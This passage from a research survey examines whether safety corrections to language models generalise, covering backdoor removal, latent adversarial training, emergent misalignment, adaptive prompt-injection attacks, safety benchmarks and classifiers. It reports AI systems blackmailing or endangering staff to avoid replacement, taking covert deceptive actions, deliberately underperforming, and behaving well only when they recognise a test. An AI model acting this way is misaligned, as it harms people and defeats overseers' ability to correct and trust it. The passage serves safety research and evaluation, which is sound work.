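| Patcher | 0–1% | 92–94% |

The harmful prompts without the trigger taught the model almost nothing, probably because it already refused them. The 150 triggered prompts asked for different things and shared only the trigger, so the model could learn to refuse them by breaking the link between trigger and compliance. The fix also worked on test prompts from a different collection, so it extended to unseen members of the class. Knowing the trigger was not enough on its own, though. When Gao and colleagues gave the exact trigger to an older repair method, 10% to 32% of the attacks still succeeded.

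Attackers planted all of these backdoors, usually with the phrase "Current year: 2026" as the trigger, so the cause was confined to a few tokens. Patcher also removed a trigger that was a scenario with no fixed wording, cutting its success from 72% to 1%. But the cause of an ordinary failure may not be confined to a few tokens. In a past-tense request, the tense runs through the whole sentence, and the highest-scoring words might instead be the ones that name the harmful subject.

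### Writing cases around a group of failures

When no phrase causes a failure, developers have to work out what does and write examples that trigger it. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) automates this with a system called Forge, in which a language model reads failed attempts and groups them by shared mechanism. For example, an agent asked to follow every classical musician with enough followers on Spotify missed one because it looked only at the first page of results. Later, it accepted only two of ten payment requests for the same reason. Forge grouped both failures under incomplete search through pages, a description that isn't specific to music or payments.

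It then writes four kinds of new cases for each group, and a second agent discards cases that are wrong or miss the point. For the grandmother prompt, the four kinds might look like this.

| Kind of case | Purpose | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Same cause, new details | A message to trick an uncle into revealing his card number | Refuse |
| Negative | Similar, but the correction should not apply | Help a grandmother reset her bank password | Answer |
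| Boundary | One change that reverses the right response | A message to trick a grandmother into coming to her surprise party | Answer |
| Stress | Same cause, with distractions | The original request inside a long account of the family's finances | Refuse |

The worked example with four prompts shows why a negative case can help. Training on the grandmother prompt alone could not get all four right, because the harmless reset request was more similar to it (0.6) than the past-tense question was (0.4). Suppose the company also trains the model to keep the reset request's score at −1, and that the reset request's similarity is 0.5 to the uncle prompt and 0.1 to the past-tense question. To raise the grandmother prompt by 2 and leave the reset request unchanged, the weights must move by 3.125 times the grandmother prompt's features minus 1.875 times the reset request's. The past-tense question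 then rises by 0.4 × 3.125 − 0.1 × 1.875 ≈ 1.06, which takes it to +0.06, and the uncle prompt reaches about +0.88. The model now handles all four prompts correctly.

The result depends on the assumed similarities. If the past-tense question had a similarity of 0.3 to the reset request, it would end at −0.31 and the model would still answer it. Negative cases therefore help most when they resemble the failure in its incidental features and differ from the other variants.

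Yuan and Qian mainly used Forge to improve the written instructions given to a model with fixed weights. On eight benchmarks, the original instructions scored 55.7% on average, and an automatic search for better ones raised this to 64.2%. Adding new training cases generated from random examples lowered it to 62.4%. Generating them from groups of failures raised it to 68.2%, and using the four kinds of case raised it to 72.2%. So extra data helped only when it addressed the cause of a failure.

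A smaller experiment trained the weights as well. With the same number of training steps, adding Forge's cases raised test scores on three tasks, from 57% to 65%, 69% to 73%, and 43% to 51%. The experiment did not include randomly generated cases for comparison, and overall scores do not show whether any particular failure class disappeared.

The online post *Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes two ways to broaden training data, using the example of teaching a network to recognise forks. One is to vary irrelevant features, such as the lighting or the pattern on the handle, so that the network learns to ignore them. The other is to vary a feature that matters, for example by adding forks with two or six tines, which requires somebody to decide whether those count as forks. The post offers an argument without experiments, but the same distinction applies to refusals. Translating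 a request varies something irrelevant, whereas to include the surprise-party case, the company must decide what kind of deception it objects to.

Which examples developers choose can matter as much as how varied they are. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small language model trained on children's stories reached a validation loss more than 3% lower after further training on the texts most unlike its original data than after training on the most familiar texts. This was a toy experiment, with misspelled words as the only unfamiliar feature. The result fits the finding that chat models learned much more from prompts likely to draw a harmful reply than from prompts unlikely to draw one.

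### Disturbing the internal signals

Writing variants still requires someone to guess which inputs belong to the class. *Latent adversarial training*, which Tseng and colleagues proposed for Go programs, tries to avoid this guess by disturbing the network's activations during training. Activations are the internal signals a network computes from its input. Two prompts with no words in common may lead to similar activations by the time the model produces a reply, so a model trained to refuse despite these disturbances might also resist wordings that nobody has thought of.

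The training has the same min-max form as ordinary adversarial training. Let $h$ be the activations at some layer for a harmful prompt $x$. The attack adds a disturbance $\epsilon$ of fixed size $\lambda$,

$$h'=h+\lambda\,\frac{\epsilon}{\|\epsilon\|},$$

and chooses its direction to make a harmful reply as likely as possible:

$$\epsilon^{*}=\arg\max_{\epsilon}\;\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x,h').$$

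Training then updates the weights $\theta$ so that the model refuses under this disturbance, while another loss term keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones. Activations are continuous, so gradients can guide the search directly, which they can't do with words.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applied the idea to models with up to 7 billion parameters. It disturbed the residual stream, the running signal that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, and tested the models on planted triggers and new attacks. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) later steered the attack towards a particular harmful reply, as in the formula above. Other researchers skip the search for a disturbance and move the activations for harmful prompts towards those for harmless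 ones, which removes much of the model's tendency to refuse.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, say these methods greatly improve robustness but argue that the attacks the methods generate are too similar. Each search produces one direction, which usually makes the model comply in one straightforward way, whereas people get past refusals through role-play, hypothetical stories, code and other languages. Hu and colleagues' results suggest the same problem, since training that disturbed the embeddings of fixed prompts did little against new natural prompts.

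Chen, Wang and colleagues search for several disturbances at once. They apply each one at an early layer and measure the average shift it causes at a later layer across a batch of harmful prompts. These average shifts form the columns of a matrix, and the search maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. If two disturbances each cause a shift of length 3, the nuclear norm is about 4.2 when the shifts point the same way and 6 when they are at right angles. The search therefore favours disturbances with different effects. It also favours effects that are consistent across prompts, since inconsistent ones partly cancel in the average.

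The search doesn't require an example of a harmful reply. The model normally refuses harmful prompts, so a large change in its activations tends to produce something other than a refusal. Chen, Wang and colleagues grouped the resulting replies by meaning and found more variety than with earlier methods. After training, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters resisted jailbreaks substantially better, kept their general abilities, and did not refuse too many borderline harmless requests. The tests used seven attacks, including translated prompts and requests hidden in code.

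Varied disturbances still do not necessarily cover the whole class. The method searches for activations that the model can be pushed into, and some real prompts may produce activations outside that set. Adding natural prompts, as Hu and colleagues did, covers some of these activations, but someone must again decide which prompts to write.

### Teaching the reason before the examples

Many rules can fit the same set of examples. To address this, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, add a stage between pretraining and the usual training on good conduct. In this stage the model reads a large, varied collection of generated documents about its *model spec*, a text that describes how its developers want it to behave and why.

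The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One spec attributed them to a concern for affordability and the other to a fondness for American culture. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B each read documents about one spec, and both then trained on the same conversations about cheese. The copy given the affordability spec went on to prefer affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that had read the documents but had not trained on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

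The model learned what to say about cheese from the cheese conversations, and the documents determined which broader rule it drew from those conversations. This is direct evidence that developers can influence how far and in which direction a correction spreads without changing the corrected examples.

A more realistic test used scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail tests, in which a company's email agent can leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. The training examples were ordinary conversations with a single question and answer. Training on both these conversations and the documents cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3 32B. Training without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning, left the rate at 48% for Qwen2.5 and 14% for Qwen3.

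Adding the documents also meant that 10 to 60 times less conversation data was needed for the same result, depending on the model and on whether the conversations included reasoning. However, with enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached nearly zero without the documents. At that point the test could no longer distinguish the two methods, so the benefit for developers who train on far more data is uncertain.

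The spec in this experiment discussed the fear of termination, the temptation to let ends justify means, and Buddhist ideas about impermanence, all of which are close to the temptation in the tests. The result is therefore strong evidence that a principle learned from documents can carry over from chat to action, but weaker evidence that it would prevent kinds of misconduct the spec did not discuss. *Teaching Claude Why* reports a similar benefit from documents about Claude's constitution.

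Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared three versions of a spec with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one, as long as the second, added detailed sub-rules. Both longer versions lowered the rate of harmful actions. The version with explanations did most to prevent a model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. A rule without its reason leaves more room for readings that fit its wording but defeat its purpose. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted rules this way 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations.

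### Corrections that reached further than expected

Robustness from adversarial training on one category of photographs can spread to other categories. In *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) trained networks on all ten categories of CIFAR-10 but attacked the pictures of only one category during training. They measured accuracy under attack on the other nine, which is close to zero without any adversarial training. Attacking only the cars raised it to 17.1%, and attacking only the cats raised it to 37.8%. When they attacked every category, the nine categories other than cats averaged about 72%, so attacking only the cats gave roughly half the full benefit.

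Training against attacks on cats gave 53% accuracy on attacked trucks, while training against attacks on cars gave only 35%, so robustness did not spread according to what a person would consider similar. Training against attacks on categories that are hard to classify, mostly animals, protected the other categories best, though the advantage of hard examples shrank on more complex datasets. On ImageNet, attacking half of the training pictures recovered most of the robustness that comes from attacking all of them.

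These networks had seen ordinary labelled pictures of every category, and the attack was always the same kind of small pixel change, so a general resistance to such changes probably carried over. The ordinary pictures may also explain the apparent conflict with Lee and colleagues, who found that adversarial training on only the hardest pictures failed. Their networks had no easy pictures to learn the categories from, while Losch and colleagues trained networks on every picture and limited only the attacks.

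A language model's correction can also carry over to new wording. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, tested whether models keep a correct medical diagnosis while a user argues against it for three rounds without new evidence, for instance by posing as a senior doctor. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters kept 1.55% of its correct diagnoses. Training on good single answers with their reasoning raised this to 6.38%. Training on whole conversations in which the model defended its diagnosis raised it to 99.84%.

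The researchers then had another model reword or translate the users' arguments. On 200 such cases, a trained model held its position 99.75% of the time. When given misinformation on general subjects, it kept 63% to 86% of its correct beliefs across four sets of questions, compared with 25% to 50% before training. The rewritten arguments were new to the model but used the same four kinds of pressure as its training, so they did not test new kinds of attack.

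The correction also spread to situations where it did harm. When the model's first answer was wrong and the user supplied valid evidence, it changed its answer in only 59.69% of cases, compared with 98.01% and 78.43% for two other training methods. The model had learned to stand firm more thoroughly than it had learned when to do so. Forge's negative cases are meant to prevent this kind of error, and here they would be conversations in which the user is right.

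### Emergent misalignment

The effects of training on narrow bad examples sometimes spread much further than those of developers' corrections. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that models trained to write insecure code without mentioning the risk also began to misbehave on questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Others have since produced it by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, recommendations of extreme sports and unpopular tastes in music. Unlike a model that has only stopped refusing harmful requests, a model with emergent misalignment gives harmful answers to harmless ones. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect occurs across model families and sizes, though the measured rate can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

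The effect weakens as prompts get further from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of six models before any harmful training and used them to calculate how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average of the training prompts. They then trained the models on the harmful data and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil their replies were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance and the evil rating of its reply averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before the harmful training. The researchers report the layer with the strongest correlation in each case, but many other layers gave similar results.

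Part of this may reflect the type of prompt. For the medical, financial and sports data, prompts that allowed freer answers were also closer to the training data. This was not true for the insecure code, so the type of prompt cannot be the whole explanation. Rewriting the same content as code instead of advice also roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activations before training could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict the spread mainly from the training data. They built over 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misconduct, such as deception and flattery, each about whether training on a dataset would raise one kind of misconduct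 by more than harmless training does.

Leading language models did little better than chance when asked directly to predict whether training on a dataset would increase misconduct. The best method had one model read the data and rate how strongly it pushed towards each kind of misconduct, then combined the ratings with a few base rates. This method correctly ranked a case in which misconduct rose above one in which it did not about 80% of the time. Misconduct rose in only about 22% of test cases, but some of those cases used harmless data, so this is not the share of harmful datasets that led to wider misconduct. The questions were multiple choice, and filtering training data with these ratings gave no clear improvement in open conversations.

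### Why some training spreads and some does not

Researchers have proposed several explanations of emergent misalignment, and these lead to different predictions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the question as contested, partly because studies use different models and training set-ups, which makes their explanations hard to test against each other. The results on specs and varied data suggest another way training can spread.

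| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Closeness: training affects inputs that the network already represents as similar | Spread fades with distance and changes with the format of the data |
| Character: training changes what sort of assistant the model presents itself as | Spread reaches unrelated subjects, through much the same internal change whatever the dataset |
| Ease: the broad rule is simpler for training to reach than the narrow one | Runs that fit the data equally well without spreading are rare |
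| Coverage: the examples and their explanations rule out narrower rules | Varied cases or stated reasons widen the spread, and repetition does not |

The first explanation extends local elasticity to a whole training run. Local elasticity means that a training step has less effect on inputs that are less similar to the one trained on. This explanation has the most direct support, because two groups could predict the pattern before training. However, the inputs that are close in activations can differ from the ones people expect, as in the example of the cats and trucks.

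Evidence for a change of character is mixed. In the data of Chen, Lee and colleagues, the strongest push towards any single kind of misconduct predicted how many kinds would appear, with a correlation of 0.79. They read this as evidence that the model takes on a broadly bad character. Earlier work had found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice shared an internal direction associated with misconduct. Li, Dai and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, whose directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model. But the direction from insecure code was unrelated to the medical one (−0.04), and removing the code direction from the medically trained model made that model behave worse. When they instructed a model to play an evil character, its answers were no worse on prompts close to the training data than on distant ones. A change of character may contribute,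 but it does not explain why the misconduct fades with distance from the training data.

Zhang and colleagues tested something close to the third explanation. They varied the learning schedule to look for runs that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better on broad questions, and found no strong example. This is consistent with the idea that training reaches the broad rule more easily, though a limited search cannot rule out a narrow solution.

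The fourth explanation accounts for corrections better than for emergent misalignment. The cheese experiment supports it most directly, because only the stated reasons differed. The explanation also fits the success of ethical explanations in Anthropic's transcripts and the failure of randomly generated cases in Forge. On its own, it does not explain why training on thousands of similar examples of insecure code would affect a model's behavior more broadly.

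None of these experiments directly explains why training on bad examples often generalizes further than training on corrections, but one plausible reason is how developers choose the examples. A safety-trained model already tends to behave well, and failure samples are the cases this tendency missed, so a small adjustment is enough to fit them. Harmful training data contradicts the tendency on every example, so weakening it lowers the loss on all of them at once. If this is right, a correction will spread further when the model fails across a whole region of inputs, as the medical model did when users argued with it, than when it fails on scattered exceptions.

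## How to test whether a fix covers the class

Developers usually can't predict how far a correction will spread, so they have to measure it on inputs not used in training. The same corrected model can look completely fixed on one set of inputs and hardly fixed on another, depending on where the inputs come from.

### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

Suppose the company has trained its chat model to refuse the grandmother prompt and 400 English rewordings of it that another language model wrote. The company can now test the model in four ways.

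| Test | What the company does | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained sample | Sends the grandmother prompt again | The training took effect | Whether the model handles any other prompt |
| Same generator | Sends 100 new rewordings by the same language model | The model did more than memorise 401 prompts | Whether it learned only that generator's style |
| Kind left out | Sends translations, after training on none | The fix reaches at least one new kind of variant | Other kinds, including those nobody thought of |
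| Fresh attack | Has someone search for failures in the corrected model | This search, with this much effort, found nothing | Whether a better search would succeed |

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the gap between the same-generator test and the kind-left-out test. Fomin trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's activations, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, and scored them by the probability of ranking a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 99.7% on new prompts from the training datasets, but 91.2% when Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested on it. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

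High scores on familiar datasets did not predict which new datasets a classifier would fail on. Classifiers built on Llama and on a small Qwen model both scored above 99% on familiar data. When Fomin left a dataset of attacks on agents out of training, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of those attacks and the Qwen classifier caught none.

Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly by recognising the dataset, which Fomin found is easy to do. But removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the overall score, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

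Some classifiers pass the kind-left-out test. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for prompts that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing family, with no false alarms. The harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so the false-alarm rate was measured only with a same-generator test.

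Passing a fixed set of tests often doesn't predict how a defence will perform against a new attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Defences that stopped nearly all fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks were run on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases and the fixed attacks on 420 cases, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

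A fresh attack that fails is harder to interpret. *RAISED* (2026) describes an automatic search for attacks on a new defence against prompt injection. The search got no feedback to improve its attempts, so it never really tested the defence. The researchers did not count its failure as evidence of robustness and limited their claims to fixed attacks. A search that beats the uncorrected model and then fails against the corrected one would be better evidence, because it would at least show that the search works.

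### PatchBench

A model that refused every prompt would pass all four tests. For each repaired failure, *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures whether the model refuses close variants and whether it still answers harmless prompts that resemble the original.

They first needed real failures, since there is nothing to fix when a model already refuses a prompt. They started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets and removed duplicates, malformed items and prompts without a clear harmful purpose. They sent the remaining 15,314 to eight openly available models. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text and refusals, identified 6,380 cases in which a model gave an unsafe answer. A language model then ranked the cases for each of the eight models by comparing them in pairs and judging which answer was more harmful. The researchers read the top 200 cases for each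 model and kept 50, which gave 400 confirmed failures.

For each failure, another language model, Mistral Large, wrote 29 related prompts. Nineteen are harmful variants: ten paraphrases, a French and a Spanish translation, three versions with different punctuation, three with spelling or grammar mistakes, and one with upper and lower case swapped. The other ten are harmless. Five keep the structure of the request but give it an innocent purpose, and five use its most alarming words in an innocent question. For the grandmother prompt, these might be "Write a message that persuades my grandmother to visit me" and "Why do banks tell customers never to share a password?"

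The *harmful neighbour correction score* is the percentage of the 20 harmful prompts (the original and its 19 variants) that the model refuses. The *benign neighbour preservation score* is the percentage of the ten harmless neighbours that it does not refuse. A model that refuses 18 of the harmful prompts and three of the harmless ones scores 90 on the first and 70 on the second.

Canesse and colleagues used these scores to compare four methods of *steering*, which changes a model's activations while it processes a prompt, not its weights. AST pushes the activations towards refusal on every prompt. CAST applies the same push only when the activations resemble those of harmful prompts. AlphaSteer calculates a separate push for each prompt, designed to be zero when the prompt is harmless. AdaSteer combines a push towards refusal with one that counteracts it on harmless prompts. Each table cell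 gives the correction score, then the preservation score, both averaged over the model's 50 failures.

| Model | No steering | AST | CAST | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 |
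| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 |

AST and AdaSteer corrected Gemma's failures equally well, but Gemma refused more than 70% of the harmless neighbours with AST and about 13% with AdaSteer. A test using only harmful prompts would miss this difference, and would rank AST as the best method or within a point of the best on every model.

Developers often check for side effects with a broad test such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on general knowledge, but the results for CAST show how much such a test can miss.

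| Model with CAST | Change in MMLU accuracy | Change in preservation score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −3.44 points | −16.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | −1.16 points | −7.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.07 points | −26.3 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.52 points | −22.0 points |

The two models that lost the least general knowledge also began to refuse harmless neighbours most often. Most exam questions are very different from harmful requests, so they probably didn't trigger CAST. The harmless neighbours were similar enough to harmful requests to trigger it, much as the harmless request for a password reset was similar enough to the grandmother prompt for the correction to affect it.

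The kind of damage also varied. The harmless prompts that AlphaSteer made Llama refuse mostly had the same structure as the harmful one, while those that CAST made Gemma refuse mostly shared its alarming words. On a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, AlphaSteer corrected the most failures (79.7) but preserved the fewest harmless answers (74.8). AST corrected fewer failures (62.5) and preserved more harmless answers (94.5). The trade-off also appears in this larger model, but the methods rank differently there.

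Canesse and colleagues had GPT-4o write the variants to check whether their results depended on the language model that wrote them. The average scores ranked the methods in the same order. But they had fitted the methods partly on other prompts from the same benchmark, so the benchmark is close to a same-generator test for these methods. It also has no past-tense questions, role-play or new attacks. The experiments covered steering, not retraining, though developers could calculate the same two scores for a retrained model.

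### Safety classifiers on newly written prompts

Another weakness of public tests is that developers may have trained on them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten safety classifiers, which companies use to screen requests to a chat model, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best classifier overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The margin of error for the 145 new prompts is about 8.2 percentage points, far smaller than the drop.

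The public set includes several hundred harmless prompts, while 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful. This difference hardly affects the comparison for Qwen3Guard, because its separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts imply that it also caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts.

The drop may have happened because the classifier overfitted to the style of public prompts, or because its training data included some of the public test prompts. The new prompts may also just be harder. In many public prompts the harmful purpose is explicit, but Young hid it in the new ones behind plausible professional situations. In one, the writer claims to work for a supplier and asks how to access the company's database. On 28 prompts with a business setting, the classifiers were wrong 96.8% of the time on average.

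Young says the experiment can't show whether the classifier failed because it had memorised the public prompts or because the new prompts were disguised. Testing it on newly written prompts in the old, open style would help. If it failed on those too, memorisation was probably the cause, and if it passed, the disguise probably was.

The size of the drop alone is a poor measure of quality. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it had already done badly on the public prompts.

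### How many variants are enough

A perfect score on a small test can hide a fairly high failure rate. If a model fails on a share $p$ of variants, it handles $n$ independently chosen variants without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Variants tested, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
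|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a 1% failure rate gives an attacker a 63% chance of a success in 100 independent tries.

The formula assumes the variants are independent. Ten paraphrases of one request written by one language model tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated variants.

The limits also apply only to the kinds of variant tested. Suppose the model refuses 300 present-tense rewordings but answers every past-tense one. The 1% limit is correct for the present tense, but the model fails on at least half of all harmful requests if half of them are in the past tense.

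The same calculation applies roughly to kinds of variant. The detector of attempts to extract hidden instructions passed its tests on all four families of attack. Each test included about 1,000 attacks, enough to judge one family. But even if the researchers had drawn the four families at random from all that exist, four passes would be compatible with failure on up to 53% of families.

### How training spoils a test

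A test stops being a fair measurement once it influences the training. When Anthropic trained a model on scenarios resembling its blackmail tests, the test results improved but the results of a broader held-out audit did not. The original 22% failure rate had been a useful warning of a broad problem. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like scenarios risky because it makes misconduct harder for developers to detect without reducing it much.

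Developers can spoil a test by using it to choose between versions of a model, even if they never train on it. Suppose 20 versions all fail on 10% of variants, and the developers test each on 20 fresh variants. Each version has a 12% chance of a perfect score, so the chance that at least one gets it is about 93%. The developers would then release a version that seems fixed but is no better than the others. They would need another test that played no part in the choice to notice the mistake.

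Spoiling can also be accidental. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to the reward calculation. This happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The chain of thought is better evidence of a model's intentions if training has not rewarded or punished its contents. The error went unnoticed for a long time, though Redwood Research estimates that a few hours of checking should have revealed it.

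Redwood Research also warns that training on honeypots, or on examples that look like them, might make a model better at recognising tests. This could happen if the developer generates the training and test scenarios in the same way and real use looks different from both.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. This possibility complicated a 2025 attempt at a class-wide fix. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, to train two models not to take *covert actions*, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the models learned a short list of principles against deception and reasoned about them before acting.

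The test excluded the training scenarios and used 26 evaluations that different researchers had built with different methods and for different uses. After training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But on conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two results are not directly comparable because OpenAI measured them differently, and it does not fully know why the second improvement was smaller.

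Some of the improvement may depend on the models noticing that they are being tested. After the training, they reasoned more often about being in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they added them. OpenAI adds that a model that has learned to hide its scheming would look the same from the outside as one that has stopped.

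Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, later traced this reasoning through o3's training. During a stage that taught general skills, before any safety training, the share of alignment test runs in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. They also tracked *metagaming*, a broader category that covers any reasoning about how a situation might be graded or monitored. The table compares a version from late in the skills training with the released model.

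| Test | Runs with metagaming | Runs with misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming on questions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In the log test, the model may have learned to act honestly for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded. The researchers are still working on a way to tell which happened. In the other test, metagaming and misconduct rose together, so reasoning about a test does not always make a model behave better. A model can also guess wrong about what the test rewards.

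Other evidence suggests that recognising a test often has little effect on a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked that they were being tested. Another study it cites found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Developers therefore have to check each model for this effect, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by weakening the signals linked to test situations.

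Many models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one transcript of each type, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. In all three commercial families, the newest model did best. Because the researchers asked directly, the results don't show how often a model would raise the question unprompted or change its behaviour because of the answer.

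This has already affected safety assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. Some evaluators now study test recognition itself. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, the organization's May 2026 assessment of Meta's Muse Spark covered evaluation awareness as well as sabotage and attempts to escape oversight.

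### Keeping some failures out of training

The most direct precaution is to choose some kinds of failure before training starts and never train on them. The company might train on rewordings and past-tense questions, and keep translations and role-play for testing. But it then gives up some of the varied examples that help a fix generalize, and it knowingly leaves the held-out failures uncorrected while it runs the test.

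Testing on each kind in turn gives more information but needs a separate training run for every kind. Fomin's simple classifiers took minutes to train, but Fomin notes that the method could require too much compute for larger models. Setting aside the same few kinds every time takes less compute, though the result depends on which kinds the company chose.

If the model does badly on the held-out test, the company will want to train on those failures too, and will then need new ones to test the retrained model. It could also use the held-out test to choose a training method and then train the final model on everything. The test result would then estimate how well the method handles a new kind of failure, but the company would have no held-out examples left to test the model it releases.

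A fresh attack avoids this problem but can cost far more than the fix, as it did in the nine-round Go experiment.
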